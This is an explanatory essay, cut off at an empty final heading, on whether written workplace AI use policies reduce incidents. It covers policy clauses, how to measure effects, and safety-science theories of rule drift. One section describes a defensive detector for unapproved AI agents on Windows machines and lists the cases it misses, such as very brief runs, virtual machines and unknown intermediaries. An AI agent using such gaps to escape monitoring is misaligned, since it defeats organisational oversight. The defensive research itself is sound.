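# Do written AI use policies reduce incidents or mainly document intentions?

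## What an AI use policy is and what it is meant to prevent

An AI use policy is an organisation's set of written rules on which AI tools its people may use, for what work, with which data and with what checks. Many employers began writing these policies after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly to stop staff from putting confidential material into chatbots and from passing on false or biased output as finished work.

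Older office software needed fewer rules of this kind because it was harder to get. Thomas Niebel, a co-author of ZEW's survey *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, points out that firms once had to invest substantially before a new digital technology reached their staff. This gave firms control over what people used. Employees can now open a chatbot without asking anybody, and using one that the organisation has not approved or does not know about is usually called shadow AI. The survey, which covered about 1,500 German companies in March and April 2026, found that few ban generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Only 4 per cent do so in the information economy, which comprises IT, media and knowledge-intensive services, and 8 per cent in manufacturing. Far more, 22 and 39 per cent respectively, tolerate it without clear guidelines.

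Estimates of how common AI use policies are vary a good deal with who is surveyed. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and human resources staff, and 68 per cent reported a formal policy on AI use at work, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Among large employers the share was 79 per cent. Respondents to a law firm's survey probably work for firms that take legal advice, so the true figure may be lower. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), a poll of IT audit, security and privacy professionals, 38 per cent reported a formal, comprehensive policy and another 30 per cent a limited one.

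Employees give lower numbers. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries around the turn of 2025, and 40 per cent of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The polling company Gallup found that 30 per cent of US employees knew of guidelines or formal policies. The samples differ, and Littler's year-on-year jump suggests that timing explains part of the gap. Some employees may also be unaware of their workplace's policy.

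### The clauses

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) together contain most of the usual clauses of an AI use policy. The two were issued within two months of each other.

AI use policies generally start with which tools staff may use. *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Policies in the Workplace*, a guide for employers by Kelley, Skidgel and Wang on Littler's website, recommends forbidding any AI system that the policy does not expressly approve. The Interior Department instead lets staff use public tools, including free personal accounts with chatbot companies, as long as they keep sensitive data out of them and follow all other guidance. Its main distinction is between what is inside and outside the "trust boundary", the department's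 term for a computing environment that works like a security fence around the data.

Under the data clause, Interior staff may put sensitive data, such as personal information or papers on decisions not yet taken, only into tools that run inside an approved boundary. Employees must work out whether a document is sensitive, from its markings or by asking. They must also notice which mode a tool is in, because a "work" mode may be cleared for sensitive data, while a "web" mode, which sends prompts over public networks, never is. Both checks are a lot to expect of someone pasting in a paragraph. The Energy Department adds that prompts must respect a tool's limits both individually and "aggregated", presumably because a series of harmless questions can together reveal sensitive information.

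These policies also require users to check AI output. Energy Department staff must fact-check it, judge whether it fits the context and look for hallucinations (statements the model made up), with effort "commensurate with the risks and intended use". Under a statewide rule on generative AI, California courts ask for "reasonable steps" to verify accuracy and correct errors. The Interior Department requires human review of anything that goes into an official document. None of these policies specifies how much checking is enough, so a quick skim and a line-by-line comparison can both pass as compliance.

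Disclosure rules let people use AI if they declare it, but the threshold for declaring it varies widely. Interior Department staff should cite the tool, with month and year, in official content that AI generated or "significantly influenced". The Energy Department requires a label only for direct AI output with legal or binding effect. California Courts (2025) require one when a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one paragraph of an AI-generated notice would not have to disclose the AI use. The State of Oregon instead uses a grid that ties a supervisor's sign-off to the type of document and the rough share of AI text in it.

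Training clauses vary in strength. The Interior Department "highly" encourages training. The Energy Department gave itself six months after releasing its policy to set compulsory training requirements. The State of Iowa's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* requires training from the start and has a central department approve the curriculum. Oregon lists loss of access, disciplinary action and possible legal consequences as penalties, while the Interior memorandum has no penalties clause.

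### What comes with the text

A policy is a text, so the training it promises is a separate measure, as are the technical controls, monitoring and sanctions that organisations often add to it. A technical control makes a forbidden act harder or impossible, for example by blocking a site or disabling paste. Monitoring shows the organisation what people do with the tools. Sanctions are the penalties the organisation imposes, as opposed to those the policy only lists. Kelley and colleagues suggest that employers consider having IT block certain tools outright, training managers to watch for unapproved ones and auditing compliance from time to time.

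Many employers have a written policy without the restrictions or training to support it. In Littler's survey, 68 per cent have a formal policy, 54 per cent restrict what people may enter into AI tools, 43 per cent give training on specific approved tools and 25 per cent train employees on legal, compliance or ethical risks. These figures imply that at least a fifth of the employers with a policy don't restrict data, and at least a third give no tool-specific training. The true shares are higher if some employers have these measures but no policy.

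If an organisation announces a rule on AI use and blocks the main public chatbots in the same month, a later fall in leaks does not show that the written rule worked, because the blocking alone could have caused it.

### Incidents and violations

An incident is an event in which AI use causes harm or a breach, such as a benefits office wrongly refusing a claim because an AI summary left out a medical letter. This can happen even when the office follows all its rules. A violation is a use that breaks the policy, whether or not harm follows. An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot to tidy up an already public notice has committed a violation, even though nobody was harmed.

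Breaking a data rule is nearly the same as causing an incident. The Interior Department defines a data leak as the sharing or processing of data outside an approved trust boundary, so pasting data where the policy forbids it is itself a leak, even if no outsider reads it. Breaking a rule that requires staff to check AI output may cause no incident, because the letters they send unchecked may all be correct.

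### Five links from rule to effect

For a written rule to prevent an incident, the policy must exist, people must know it, be able to follow it and actually follow it, and following it must prevent harm. Suppose an insurance broker with 200 staff issues a short rule that client data may go only into the firm's licensed AI assistant, and that whoever sends an AI-drafted letter must first check it against the client's file. Maria handles claims there. If any of the five conditions isn't met, the rule may not protect her clients.

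1. The policy does not exist for the case at hand. Maria's video-call software has started to produce AI summaries of client calls, and the rule covers only chatbots and letters.
2. She does not know it. The rule went out by email in March and Maria joined in June.
3. She cannot follow it. The licensed assistant does not open scanned claim forms, half her files are scans, and the letters have to go out by five.
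4. She does not follow it. The firm has fixed the problem with scans, but the chatbot on her phone is still quicker and nobody has ever looked.
5. Following it does not help. Maria uses the licensed assistant and checks the letter against the file. The file itself contains an AI summary with the wrong sum in it, so letter and file agree, and the client receives a wrong figure.

The fourth failure gets most of the attention, and it is common. Almost half of the employees in the University of Melbourne study admit to using AI in ways that break company policy, and at least one law firm has had an AI policy that its lawyers did not follow. The fifth is easier to miss because the records show no problems, and more discipline would not fix it.

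Small losses at each link compound. Take some made-up numbers for the broker. The rule covers 90 per cent of the uses that would otherwise end in an incident. Staff know the rule in 80 per cent of those cases, can follow it in 80 per cent of what remains, do follow it in 70 per cent of that, and following it prevents the harm 60 per cent of the time. The share of incidents that compliance prevents is then

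0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24,

or about a quarter, although no single link looks disastrous. Even that overstates what the policy itself achieved if some of the staff would have taken the same care without it.

### What else a policy does

Another reason to have a policy, besides preventing harm, is to settle in advance who is responsible for a mistake. At the Energy Department, users "bear ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy and appropriateness of any AI output they rely on. This rule assigns blame, but it improves the output only if it makes users more careful. A written rule also makes it easier for a manager to discipline an employee who breaks it. Kelley and colleagues explicitly want businesses to have a policy before any high-risk use of AI, as protection from "open-ended liability".

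Organizations also adopt AI use policies because outsiders require or encourage them. Under California's rule, any court that did not prohibit generative AI had to adopt a use policy by 15 December 2025. A court met that particular duty by adopting the document, whether or not its staff followed it. Customers can have a similar effect. The National Law Review published advice that companies with substantial federal business may want to consider acceptable-use policies for AI, now that agencies are adopting their own AI strategies.

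The evidence on insurers comes from a neighbouring field, cyber security. Interviewers for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked British organisations why they sought Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate. One small firm was looking into it only because clients were asking. One charity said that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it, and another had come to see the higher-level certificate as "a means to an end". Some organisations probably see their AI policies the same way, but these interviews were about security certificates and cannot confirm that.

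A policy also gives permission. The Interior Department offers its examples of use to "stimulate experimentation and innovation", and suggests that managers explore rewards for responsible risk-taking that speeds up progress. Its chief AI officer both reviews risks and serves as the "lead GenAI advocate". Employees who were unsure whether they could use AI at all now know that they can. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* lists responsible-use guidelines among the factors associated with higher AI use or better opinions of it, but the association doesn't show which came first.

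A policy that permits AI use can increase exposure, which is the amount of use and so the number of chances for something to go wrong. If a policy doubles use and cuts the risk of each use by a third, incidents rise by a third. The organisation might still be better off because of the extra work done, but the policy would not have reduced incidents.

So a policy can assign blame, support a dismissal, satisfy a regulator and get staff to use AI without preventing any incidents. An organisation that wanted those results would have no reason to consider the policy a failure.

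### Two answers

People who advise on these policies mostly expect them to change behaviour. Kelley and colleagues say the basic purpose is to set clear guidelines, "thereby ensuring consistently compliant behavior by all employees". "Ensuring" is too strong, but the reasoning is sound enough. Some harmful use comes from ignorance, and an employee who learns that a public chatbot sends text outside the firm may well stop pasting client files into it, especially if the firm supplies another tool. A duty to review output adds a check before the model's work reaches the client.

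On the sceptical view, policies mainly document intentions, while what people paste into AI tools and how closely they read the output depend on deadlines, the available tools and colleagues' habits. Sceptics expect the policy to go unread until something goes wrong, and then to serve mainly as proof that the organisation had forbidden what happened. Littler's own survey report gives this view a little support, warning that policies may not protect organisations without effective training and oversight.

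An organisation's AI rules, even within a single document, can reduce incidents in some areas and mainly document intentions in others. The Interior Department's data clause comes with managed tools that staff can use for sensitive work, so it could plausibly change where they paste information, while the citation clause might only produce a stock line at the foot of a memo. Writing an intention down can also be a step towards prevention, since an IT department can hardly block unapproved tools until someone has decided which tools to approve.

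## What would count as evidence that a policy works

The obvious test of an AI use policy is to count incidents for a year before it starts and a year after. But an organisation can only count the incidents somebody reports, and a policy may change how often people report as well as how often things go wrong. The number in the incident log is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × share reported

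Suppose an organisation's staff use AI 10,000 times a year, 1 per cent of uses end in an incident, and staff report 20 per cent of incidents. That makes 100 incidents, 20 of them recorded. The organisation then introduces a policy requiring staff to check AI output and report their mistakes. Incidents fall to 0.7 per cent of uses and the reporting rate doubles to 40 per cent, so there are 70 incidents, 28 of them recorded. Recorded incidents have risen by 40 per cent even though actual incidents have fallen by 30 per cent.

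If the policy also reassures people that they may use AI, and use rises by half, 15,000 uses lead to 105 incidents and 42 records. Each use is still 30 per cent less likely to cause an incident than before, but total incidents rise slightly and the number of records more than doubles. Conversely, a policy that threatens dismissal might scare staff into reporting only 10 per cent of incidents and change nothing else. There would still be 100 incidents but only 10 records, and management would think the policy had halved incidents.

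Hospitals have kept incident logs for decades, and their reporting does vary this much. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting*, a study of incidents around surgery, says that reporting captures between 4 and 50 per cent of adverse events. *Incident reporting systems* describes a comparison in which only 15 per cent of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts were in the reporting system. In *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents*, a four-month drive to get trainee doctors to report safety events raised their reports from 15 to 29 a month.

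In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) counted about 67,000 reports from English acute hospitals for 2003 to 2005, and 1.09 million in a single year by 2013. A hospital's reporting rate had no significant association with its mortality. Reporting rates were somewhat lower where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge safety.

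Managers may cancel a good programme if they mistake a rise in reports for a rise in harm. *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* calls this the reporting paradox and recommends establishing a baseline reporting rate first, then tracking indicators that don't depend on reports. For AI use, that could mean checking a random sample of AI-assisted letters against the files every month, whether or not anyone has complained. Usage logs can measure exposure, meaning how much staff use AI, at least for approved tools.

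### Who adopts a policy, and when

Even accurate incident counts can mislead, because organisations don't adopt policies at random times. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). An organisation that writes its rules just after an incident will probably see fewer incidents afterwards, even if the rules have no effect. If incidents occur at random and average one every five years, an organisation with no policy has about an 82 per cent chance of going a year after an incident without another.

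Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and road engineers, who tend to rebuild junctions that have just had a bad run of crashes, have measured it. The *Road Safety Manual* from PIARC, the world road association, describes a study by Mountain, Maher and Fawaz of more than 900 treated sites. The study looked at the period between choosing a site and starting work on it, when the work could not have caused any fall in crashes. Overall, crashes appeared to fall by 43 per cent, but 20 percentage points of this were regression to the mean and only 23 were due to the treatment. For street lighting, the apparent fall was 27 per cent and the treatment accounted for 5 points of it. For mini-roundabouts, the apparent fall was 68 per cent and the treatment accounted for 65. An organisation with enough incidents could use the same method by counting those that happen between the decision to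 write a policy and the day it takes effect.

Comparing organisations that have a policy with those that don't is no more reliable. If organisations write policies in response to incidents, those with policies will have worse histories, and reverse causation will make the policies look harmful. Selection has the opposite effect. Careful organisations may adopt policies early and would have had few incidents anyway, so their policies look protective. Both biases can be present in the same data, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

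Some published figures don't allow even this comparison. Canale and Soulis cite IBM's finding that only 37 per cent of breached organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. This figure alone can't show whether such policies protect organisations, because IBM's sample contains only those that suffered a breach. The share with policies might also be 37 per cent among organisations that weren't breached.

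*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a survey of people who use ChatGPT at work, found that among 103 employees whose organisations had AI policies, those under usage constraints reported slightly more kinds of use, though the association was only marginally significant. The result is hard to interpret because clear limits may have made people more confident, or organisations with a lot of AI use may have seen more need for limits.

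AI tools also change while a policy is in force. If a vendor releases a model that invents fewer citations, false citations will fall in offices with and without a policy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI, does not estimate the direct effect of the order. All the developers received it on the same date, so its effect can't be separated from that of any other company-wide change at the time. Most AI use policies also start for everyone at once.

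These biases mostly make the policy look more effective than it is. *Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter, warns that a plain before-and-after comparison "almost always gives a misleadingly rosy impression". But one bias makes the policy look less effective. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) point out that safety laws often require things that businesses have partly adopted already. If an AI use policy only formalizes what careful teams were already doing, little will change on its start date, however useful the practice is.

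### How large a study has to be

An organisation with one incident every five years can't learn much from its own record. Take a rate of 0.2 incidents per organisation a year and a policy that cuts it by 30 per cent, to 0.14. *Sample Size Rates*, a teaching sheet that draws on a handbook for field trials in tropical medicine, gives the amount of observation each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

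Here a and b are the two incident rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of this size (the study's power). The result is 7.84 × 0.34 / 0.0036, or about 740 organisation-years in each group. Researchers would have to follow 740 organisations with the policy and 740 without it for a year, and would expect roughly 104 incidents in the first group and 148 in the second.

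That assumes they find every incident. If they find only the one in five that staff report, they need five times as many organisation-years, about 3,700 per group. If the policy changes how often staff report incidents, a larger sample can't correct for that.

Even a busy organisation may be unable to detect a policy's effect by checking its own output. In the worked example above, incidents fell from 1 per cent of uses to 0.7 per cent. To detect that difference with the same power, the organisation would have to check about 14,700 uses before the policy and as many after it, which is more than it has in a year.

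Incidents can fall noticeably after a policy is introduced without the change being statistically significant. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* reports that road casualties in Belfast fell by 22 per cent, from 131 in the year before the new limit to 102 three years after it, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Few organisations will ever have 131 AI incidents to start from, so a finding of "no significant change" after a policy will usually provide very little evidence about whether it worked.

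Violations are far more common than incidents and so easier to study. To detect a fall from 30 to 20 per cent of staff breaking a rule, each group needs 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1², or about 290 people. That number is enough only if researchers can assign the policy to individuals. In practice whole teams get it together, and teammates tend to behave alike because they share a manager, deadlines and habits. With teams of 50 and an intra-team correlation of 0.05, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 1,000 people or 20 teams per group. LibreTexts' *Introduction to trial size* cautions that such calculations give only a rough estimate.

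The correlation for AI use could well be higher than 0.05. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, the share of frequent users ranged from 20 to 71 per cent across ten teams. The lowest and highest shares came from teams with five and seven respondents, so some of the spread is due to chance.

Dyreborg and colleagues accept safety behaviour as a stand-in for accidents because accidents are rare, but a study of violations must assume the fifth link, that following the rule prevents harm.

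### A ranking of the evidence

The table puts the main kinds of evidence in order, from the most to the least convincing on whether a policy changed anything.

| Evidence | What it would look like for an AI use policy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of teams | A lottery decides which teams get the policy now and which get it next year | Too few teams; people talk across teams |
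| Staggered rollout | Branches start in different months | Keener branches may start first |
| Comparison with similar organisations | Researchers match adopters with non-adopters of the same size and trade | Adopters may be more careful in ways nobody recorded |
| Logs | IT counts pastes of client data into chatbots | Use moves to tools that IT cannot see |
| Planted test items | An auditor slips a wrong figure into an AI draft to see who catches it | Staff learn to spot the tests |
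| Surveys | Staff say whether they follow the rule | People forget, guess or hide things |
| Case reports | An organisation describes one leak | Nobody knows how many uses went well |

The ranking mixes ways of making a comparison (random assignment, staggered rollout and matched organisations) with ways of observing what people did (logs, planted items, surveys and case reports). The methods of observation rank lower because they provide no comparison on their own. A good study needs both. For example, it could assign the policy to teams by lottery and then measure how many planted errors each team catches.

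Random assignment deals with selection, regression to the mean and changing tools, because all three affect both groups alike. PIARC explains that it is rare for road schemes because engineers find it hard to justify leaving a dangerous site untreated. A company's lawyers might similarly object to leaving half the staff without rules. A waiting list partly answers this objection, because every team eventually gets the policy. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, simulating consenting employees with language models and trying organisational changes on the simulations. That might help a company choose between two drafts, but the result would still be a forecast that had to be checked against real employees.

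A staggered rollout can happen by accident. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that ordered about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The order applied to everyone at once, so the paper only describes what followed. In the first month, 31 per cent of employees used the tool for the first time. Headquarters later cut the target to 100, but some branches read the memo announcing the change as binding and others read it as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others followed later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year.

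Because some branches had switched and others had not, Gong and colleagues could make a difference-in-differences estimate. They subtracted the change in queries at branches that had not switched from the change over the same months at branches that had, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company. The lower target cut queries by 29 per employee a month, or 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the decline. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. Sales had followed similar trends in both sets of branches beforehand, which makes it less likely that the early switchers were just better run. This rule required AI use, whereas most policies limit it, but the method would work equally well for rules about data or checking.

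The same method works between companies. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studies hiring at 5,414 multinational firms by comparing those whose legal, security and purchasing staff reviewed the coding assistant GitHub Copilot earlier with those whose staff reviewed it later. A similar study could compare firms by when they approved their AI policies, provided that the late firms were not late because they were careless.

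If a policy took effect everywhere at once, an organisation can sometimes still compare incidents the policy targets with incidents it does not. Dyreborg and colleagues describe safety studies that also track a type of injury the safety measure did not target. If leaks through chatbots fall after an AI policy while leaks through misdirected email stay level, a general rise in caution is less likely to explain the fall.

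Logs record behaviour directly, but counts alone can be misleading. At the medical-device company, 12 per cent of employees who used the assistant under the original target sent exactly 200 queries, and 31 per cent of queries were repeated, personal or off-task. The totals suggested excellent compliance. Gong and colleagues could tell that some queries were sent just to appear compliant only because they had the text of every query.

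People also behave differently when they are watched. In the randomised experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers did a categorisation task with AI recommendations. When they knew that a human resources specialist would see how far they relied on the AI, their reliance fell by 14 per cent from a base of 30.5 per cent, and they did the task worse. So if a company starts monitoring on the day its policy begins, the monitoring alone could reduce AI use. The company should start measuring well before the policy begins, and measure every group in the same way.

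Planted items are useful because the tester knows the right answer. Organisers of a scientific conference, for instance, have hidden phrases in submitted papers to reveal which reviewers passed the papers to a chatbot. Surveys are weaker evidence because the AI use people admit to can differ from the use researchers measure. But surveys can show whether people know a policy, and a policy can hardly guide people who don't know it. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, 59 of 65 respondents either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details.

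A case report ranks last as evidence because it can't be used to calculate how often incidents happen. It can still show exactly how a rule failed, which a difference between two averages can't.

### Finding unapproved AI on company machines

A ban on unapproved tools is especially hard to evaluate because people don't log their use of them. Employers can monitor network traffic instead. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports figures from Netskope, a security company that sells protection against such use. In the year to October 2025, 47 per cent of people using generative AI at work did so through personal accounts that their employers don't oversee. Network monitoring misses phones on mobile connections, so if a policy pushes people from the office browser to their phones, recorded use will fall even if total use doesn't. PIARC describes a similar, still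 disputed concern that treating dangerous road sites may move crashes nearby. One early study found that crashes rose by about 9 per cent in the areas around treated sites.

Network monitoring is also a poor way to find AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on the user's computer. The traffic is encrypted, and a home-made agent may be a few dozen lines of code with nothing to install. Canale and Soulis therefore built a detector that runs on the Windows machine itself. It checks which program is connected to which AI service and whether that program is also running system commands, and it examines the machine's settings, installed software and history. It doesn't read prompts or files.

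Detection requires identifying the service a program calls, because an agent that calls an AI model and runs commands otherwise looks just like an ordinary script that calls some other website and runs commands. In November 2026 Canale and Soulis tested the detector five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. With ordinary user rights it found all 12 agents in most runs, though it found two of them in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights it found 11. It raised no false alarms, while two simpler rules based only on behaviour each flagged four of the nine harmless workloads.

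These scores overstate how well the detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected it after it failed on some of the same cases, and they scanned seconds after each agent started. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only now and then, they caught it 15 times. An agent working like that through an eight-hour day would almost certainly show up in at least one of eight hourly scans, but one that ran for only 20 minutes would be scanned once at most. For several AI providers, the detector also relies on a temporary Windows record of website names, which expired within five minutes in the tests even though the agent stayed connected. The detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine and one that connected through an unknown intermediary.

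A detector that misses most agents could still measure the proportional change in agent use after a policy takes effect, as long as it missed the same share before and after. A policy that leads people to hide their agents better would break that assumption. The detector also doesn't cover ordinary chatbot use in a browser, so it would miss an employee pasting a client's file into a public chatbot. Canale and Soulis have not yet run it across a real workforce, so it has not produced an estimate of how common unapproved agents are.

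They propose next running the detector in silent mode on a pilot group for a few weeks. Normally, the detector makes anyone with an unapproved agent acknowledge a notice about the company's policy, and this could change what they do. Silent mode, which omits this notice, would give a cleaner baseline. The monitoring could not be secret, at least in France, where employers must tell staff about such a device before it collects information about them.

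## Why written rules and daily practice come apart

Two groups of researchers have explained why people at work depart from written rules. Safety scientists mostly study rules that were meant seriously but that people gradually stopped following under the pressures of the job. Sociologists of organisations have studied rules adopted to satisfy outsiders, which people may not follow even at the start. Neither group had AI use policies in mind, so applying their theories to AI is an extrapolation, but each theory leads to testable predictions about such policies.

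### Rules and the people who write them

Anyone who writes a rule first has to imagine the task. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the task as the rule-writer pictures it "work as imagined" and the task as people carry it out "work as done". In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Hollnagel treats imagining the work as unavoidable, because nobody can plan or improve work without it. The workers themselves know the task in more detail, and Hollnagel and Clay-Williams add that the workers' priorities concern the job at hand. The two terms make it possible to compare the imagined task with the actual one "without insisting that one is right and the other is wrong".

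At the insurance broker described earlier, whoever wrote the AI rule assumed that employees would have time to compare each letter with the client's file, and didn't consider Maria's scans or her five o'clock deadline. Maria could break the rule even if she and its writer were both careful, because the writer may never have seen a scanned claim form.

In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two models of what a rule is. In one, experts design rules from above as fixed and complete limits on what workers may do, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the other, rules are "dynamic, local, situated constructions" that skilled workers build and adapt, and their skill includes recognising when a rule doesn't fit the case. A companion paper (2013) covers how organisations should manage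 their rules.

The two models predict different patterns of AI policy violations. If deviation is bad behaviour, the same few people should break the rules on every kind of task, and warnings should help. Violations should cluster around particular tasks if deviation is adaptation. For example, Maria would follow the rule for ordinary files but break it for scans, and she would mostly stop breaking it once the licensed assistant could read scans. A company could check this in its logs by comparing how much violations vary between people with how much they vary between tasks.

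Some rules may also be harder to keep because the harm they prevent is hard to see. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, observed road-maintenance crews and found that they underestimated some risks because the consequences were delayed. Pasting a client's file into a public chatbot carries a similar risk, since any harm will come much later and may never be traced to the paste. Sending a client a letter with the wrong name, by contrast, brings an angry call the next day. If the comparison holds, staff are likely to break data rules more often than rules about checking names, even when both take the same effort to follow.

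### Migration towards the boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that rules and instructions are, practically speaking, "never followed to the letter". A rule's author can't foresee every local circumstance, and usually writes for one task in isolation while the worker has several under way. As evidence, Rasmussen pointed out that civil servants can strike simply by following the rules. Even nuclear power operators, whose procedures leave little freedom, modify their instructions, and he considered their violations quite rational given the workload and the time available.

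Rasmussen pictured work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push people away from the economic boundary by asking for efficiency, and people move away from the workload boundary by saving effort. Both movements lead towards the safety boundary. Workers constantly try small variations, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and learn which ones save effort. Practice therefore moves towards danger without anyone deciding to take a risk.

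People often don't notice this migration, because a well-designed system has several defences and the failure of one has no visible effect. Suppose that Maria's department sends 500 AI-drafted letters a month, that 10 contain a wrong figure, and that three people in turn each catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them. The number of wrong letters that go out is then

10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08 a month,

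or about one a year. If Maria stops checking, 0.4 a month get through, or one every two and a half months. For several weeks she will probably see no result except that she goes home earlier. If her team leader then stops as well, reasoning that Maria has already checked, two wrong letters go out every month. How dangerous Maria's shortcut is depends on what her team leader does, and neither of them can see the other's checks.

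Rasmussen saw this pattern in the Zeebrugge disaster of 1987, in which a British car ferry capsized just outside the Belgian port. The people responsible for the ferry's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions that saved money or time in their own area, but none of them could see how those decisions combined.

Rasmussen also expected people to use up new safety margins. Drivers who get anti-lock brakes may drive faster. Safety campaigns counter this tendency, but only while someone keeps them going. This suggests that staff will check AI output less as the tools become more accurate, and that a training day will help for a while. If an auditor planted errors in AI drafts every month, the share that staff catch should decline over the year, with a brief recovery after each reminder. The decline should be steeper in teams whose output targets are rising and in teams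 that know somebody else will review their work. If busy teams still caught as many errors after a year as in the first month, Rasmussen's theory would be wrong about this kind of work.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation of these pressures that reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. The simulation confirms that the forces he assumed are enough to produce the drift, but it can't show whether they are strong enough to do so in an actual office.

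### The Black Hawk shootdown

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, used the term practical drift for a similar process, the slow movement of daily practice away from written procedure. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. That case is rare, so the rules seem excessive, and each unit settles into its own sensible routine. The danger comes when an unusual event makes the units depend on one another again, and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. *ISHN's Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a trade-magazine summary, describes employees who obey at first to avoid punishment, then begin to take risks to get the job done as they gain experience.

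Snook developed the idea from an accident over northern Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from the region to protect the Kurds. An Air Force radar plane, known as an AWACS, tracked and directed coalition aircraft. One controller on board handled aircraft heading to the no-fly zone, and another handled those inside it. Fighters had to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters arrived for the sweep about an hour after two US Army Black Hawk helicopters had flown in. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board.

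In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey trace how the safeguards failed. The helicopters were officially exempt from the rule about the sweep because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft en route. The operation's commander testified that his staff had presented this as a safety measure, since the helicopters lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots' orders listed the aircraft types for which they should turn off the anti-jamming mode, but left out Black Hawks.

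The en route controller also did not hand the helicopters over to the colleague responsible for the zone. Leveson and colleagues think this practice probably developed to save effort, because the helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers for a short visit seemed wasteful. The practice worked until the day the helicopters flew on to Irbil, deep inside the zone. The en route controller believed they were still near the border, and their symbol had disappeared from the radar screen.

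The commander thought that coordination was working. He had flown as a passenger in the helicopters, and the AWACS had seemed to be monitoring them. He was also an F-16 pilot, and his briefings included the helicopters' schedules, but only because the head of that F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them. The F-15 pilots received no such information. A manager who judges an AI use policy by the one team that checks AI output conscientiously could make the same mistake.

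Not all of this was drift. The exemption from the sweep was an official decision, but it failed at the second link because the people who needed to know about it didn't. The AWACS crews had no written procedure for helicopters in the zone, so they adapted the one for aeroplanes. In the original account, Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that had disrupted communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues dispute this, because controllers normally did not hand helicopters over even when they sat side by side.

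Some officials instead told GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, that the F-15 pilots lacked discipline. The pilots were supposed to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop them, but they did not. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) found that the operation's leadership had repeated this requirement about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off an interception. A representative of the Air Force's accident board said that making such reports "may not have been common practice", which sounds more like drift. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the reminder was not enough to make the pilots report the aircraft.

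For AI use policies, practical drift implies that incidents will cluster at handovers between teams and in unusual cases. Maria's team might stop checking routine letters because the figures always come from the same system. The complaints department might then forward one of its AI summaries to a regulator, assuming that the claims team checks everything. If most AI incidents were ordinary mistakes within a single team, the theory would add little to the observation that people sometimes skip checks.

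### How a warning becomes normal

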